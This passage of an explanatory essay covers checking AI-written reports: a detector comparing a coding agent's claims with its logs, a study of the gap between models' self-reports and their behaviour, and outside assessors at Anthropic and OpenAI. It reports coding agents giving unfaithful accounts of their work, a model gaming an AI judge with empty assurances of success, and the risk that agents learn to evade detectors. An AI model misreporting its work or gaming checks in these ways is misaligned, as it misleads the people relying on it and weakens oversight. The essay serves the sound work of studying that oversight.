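Software can also compare every claim with the record, which avoids the weakness of small samples. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check a coding agent's report. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the log, and labels each faithful or unfaithful, with reasons. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

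| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

An F1 score combines the first two rows into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The gain of almost 13 points has a 95% interval of about 10 to 15 points. Faithful claims were easier to classify, so the 93% slightly overstates how well FaithDetector classified unfaithful claims, for which its F1 score was 88.9%.

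These rates suggest that about one in five of the tested claims was unfaithful. Where errors are rarer, a larger share of the alarms will be false. Suppose that 20 claims in 1,000 are wrong and the detector performs as it did in the test. It would catch 17 of them and also flag 22 sound claims, so most of its alarms would be false. It would still save a great deal of work, because a person would find 17 errors by checking the 39 flagged claims, but fewer than one on average by checking 39 claims chosen at random.

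The accuracy figures depend on labels that one researcher assigned and another verified. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may share the detector's errors. The researchers also left out claims they couldn't settle, which were probably among the hardest. All the reports came from public software projects. If developers trained AI agents to satisfy the detector, the agents might also learn to evade it.

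For the manager's digest, the biggest limitation of this kind of detector is that it checks only the claims in a report. All three sentences on the engineer's page would pass.

### Why a checker must be independent

As with raters who share the same errors, a second checker adds little if it misses the same claims as the first.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, looked for a failure that AI judges might share with the models they judge. Each of the 25 models answered a 300-item questionnaire about its own behaviour 30 times. The models also responded to 20 everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses. Three AI judges rated all of them, except those from their own developer's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models:

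| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, often refuses) | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers and offers) | .40 | .20 | .53 |

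The AI judges' ratings of responsiveness matched the models' self-descriptions much better than the human ratings did. Response length and formatting did not explain the difference. If the finding is real, a company that used an AI judge to check an AI agent's account of itself could find good agreement where human raters would find little.

But the evidence for such a drift is weak. It appears clearly on only one trait, responsiveness, and the human ratings were closer to the self-descriptions on verbosity. The difference on responsiveness has a p-value of .042, and five independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 19% of the time. Contreras calls the pattern "suggestive, not established". The study is better evidence against self-reports, whose average correlation with human ratings was only .09. Human and AI ratings agreed fairly well, with a correlation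 of .51.

A checker's independence also depends on what it can see. Yang and colleagues cite research in which AI judges gave credit for confident closing language. They also describe a model trained to predict the output of software tools. It learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate. A checker that works from the log is less exposed to such language, so even a copy of the same model can be useful, as when gpt-5.6-luna rejected nearly all the cheats in Vaid's experiment. Broader judgements, such as whether an employee was helpful, need some human ratings for comparison.

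### The employee's right of reply

The support engineer can check his own page well because he knows about the fault and doesn't depend on the model that missed it. He could read the page before his manager rates him and add, "I spent most of March on one customer's recurring fault; these tickets show it." He has an interest in a high rating, but his manager can check the claim against the tickets. Legal rights to an explanation or a review usually help only after a decision, whereas a reply at this stage could prevent a wrong one.

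A right of reply won't remove much unearned praise. It also helps confident employees more, because those who rate themselves too low may be slower to dispute a summary. Employees who see their summaries every month also learn what the tool rewards, which could speed up the move away from mentoring. The company has to accept some of that, because employees can't correct summaries they don't see.

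The manager should receive the reply in the employee's own words. If the tool merges it into a revised summary, the fault could disappear again.

An AI agent has no comparable reason to object, but the people who use its work do. In the coding sessions, some users sent back the evidence the agent needed, such as a fresh test that still failed. Leaving the checking to users can frustrate them. Yang and colleagues classified 40% of users' messages in these disputes as dissatisfied, compared with 18% in other sessions, although the failing software may have caused some of that annoyance.

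### Direct contact and judging first

A manager who asks the engineer what took most of his time in March will soon hear about the fault. But conversation favours people who talk well about their work, as Hunter's finding about job knowledge suggests. She would learn more by going through one difficult case with him or listening to a customer call. With an AI agent, the equivalent is to use what it made. The developer whose database tables were missing restarted the server and discovered that the agent's report was false.

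She could also write down a provisional rating, with reasons, before opening the digest. Reading some of the evidence first would help too, because the AI summaries that Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested had less influence on people who had already read the customer reviews.

Judging first keeps the manager's view independent, but she can still be wrong. She may rely on last year's rating, as managers seem to have done when a software error hid employees' self-ratings. So she needs fresh evidence, and a few random tickets might be enough. If six of the engineer's 31 tickets concerned the fault, five random tickets would include at least one of them 69% of the time. If only one ticket concerned it, the chance would be 16%.

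A company could compare a manager's ratings of employees before and after she reads the AI digest. If her ratings nearly always move to match it, the digest is determining much of her final judgment. Someone who delegates to an AI agent can do something similar by writing their own tests before reading its report. Otherwise, they may choose what to check based on what the agent says it checked.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

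The public also relies on self-reports when AI developers publish assessments of their own models. In late 2026, two developers added a second source of information by giving outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it has given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

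In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People who read only Anthropic's report would not have seen this second opinion.

They can't fully check it, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories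 and decides itself what belongs in them. The public therefore gets conclusions without much of the evidence, which is another case of uncertainty absorption. METR reduces the problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

In November 2026, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One is the research nonprofit Transluce, whose pilot lasts six weeks. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce accepts no payment and can tell the public if the restrictions affected its conclusions. Another assessor, Apollo Research, has six people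 at OpenAI for four months and a similar right to explain the limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was too narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of them can read OpenAI's internal chat, and only two groups seem free to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Managers face the same problem, because a manager who sees only the documents somebody selected for her is unlikely to discover what was left out.

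The more evidence a company redacts, the more readers have to rely on the assessor's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its authority. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's disagreement over the threshold counts against the charge that it simply repeats what Anthropic tells it, but doesn't show how METR would act if a harsher finding risked its access.

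### Time, privacy and surveillance

Thorough checking takes a lot of staff time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work behind METR's assessment at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, including some fifteen interviews.

A manager's checks are smaller but happen every month. Suppose she spends an hour on each employee, with 15 minutes on raw tickets, 15 on linked claims and the employee's reply, and 30 on a conversation. This takes 12 of her 96 managing hours if she has 12 people, and 25 hours, or about a quarter of her managing time, if she has 25. Some of those conversations would happen anyway, but a company that gives managers such large teams can't also expect them to check properly. If it won't pay for the time, it should at least make pay and promotion depend less on the summaries.

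Most checks also require somebody to read more of what employees write. A random audit opens the messages of people who gave no cause for concern, and a detector for digests would need the whole record. AI agents' logs can contain private information too. According to Yang and colleagues, the creators of the coding dataset used software to remove personal details and passwords before releasing it. An employer can limit the intrusion by letting auditors open only the sources the digest already draws on, and by deleting what the auditors no longer need.

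Resisting the urge to collect more data is harder. The digest leaves out the conversation in which the engineer calmed an angry customer, because nobody recorded it. The company could start recording every call, but more monitoring could make employees more stressed and their conversations more guarded. The engineer can instead tell his manager about the conversation, and she can ask the customer about it.
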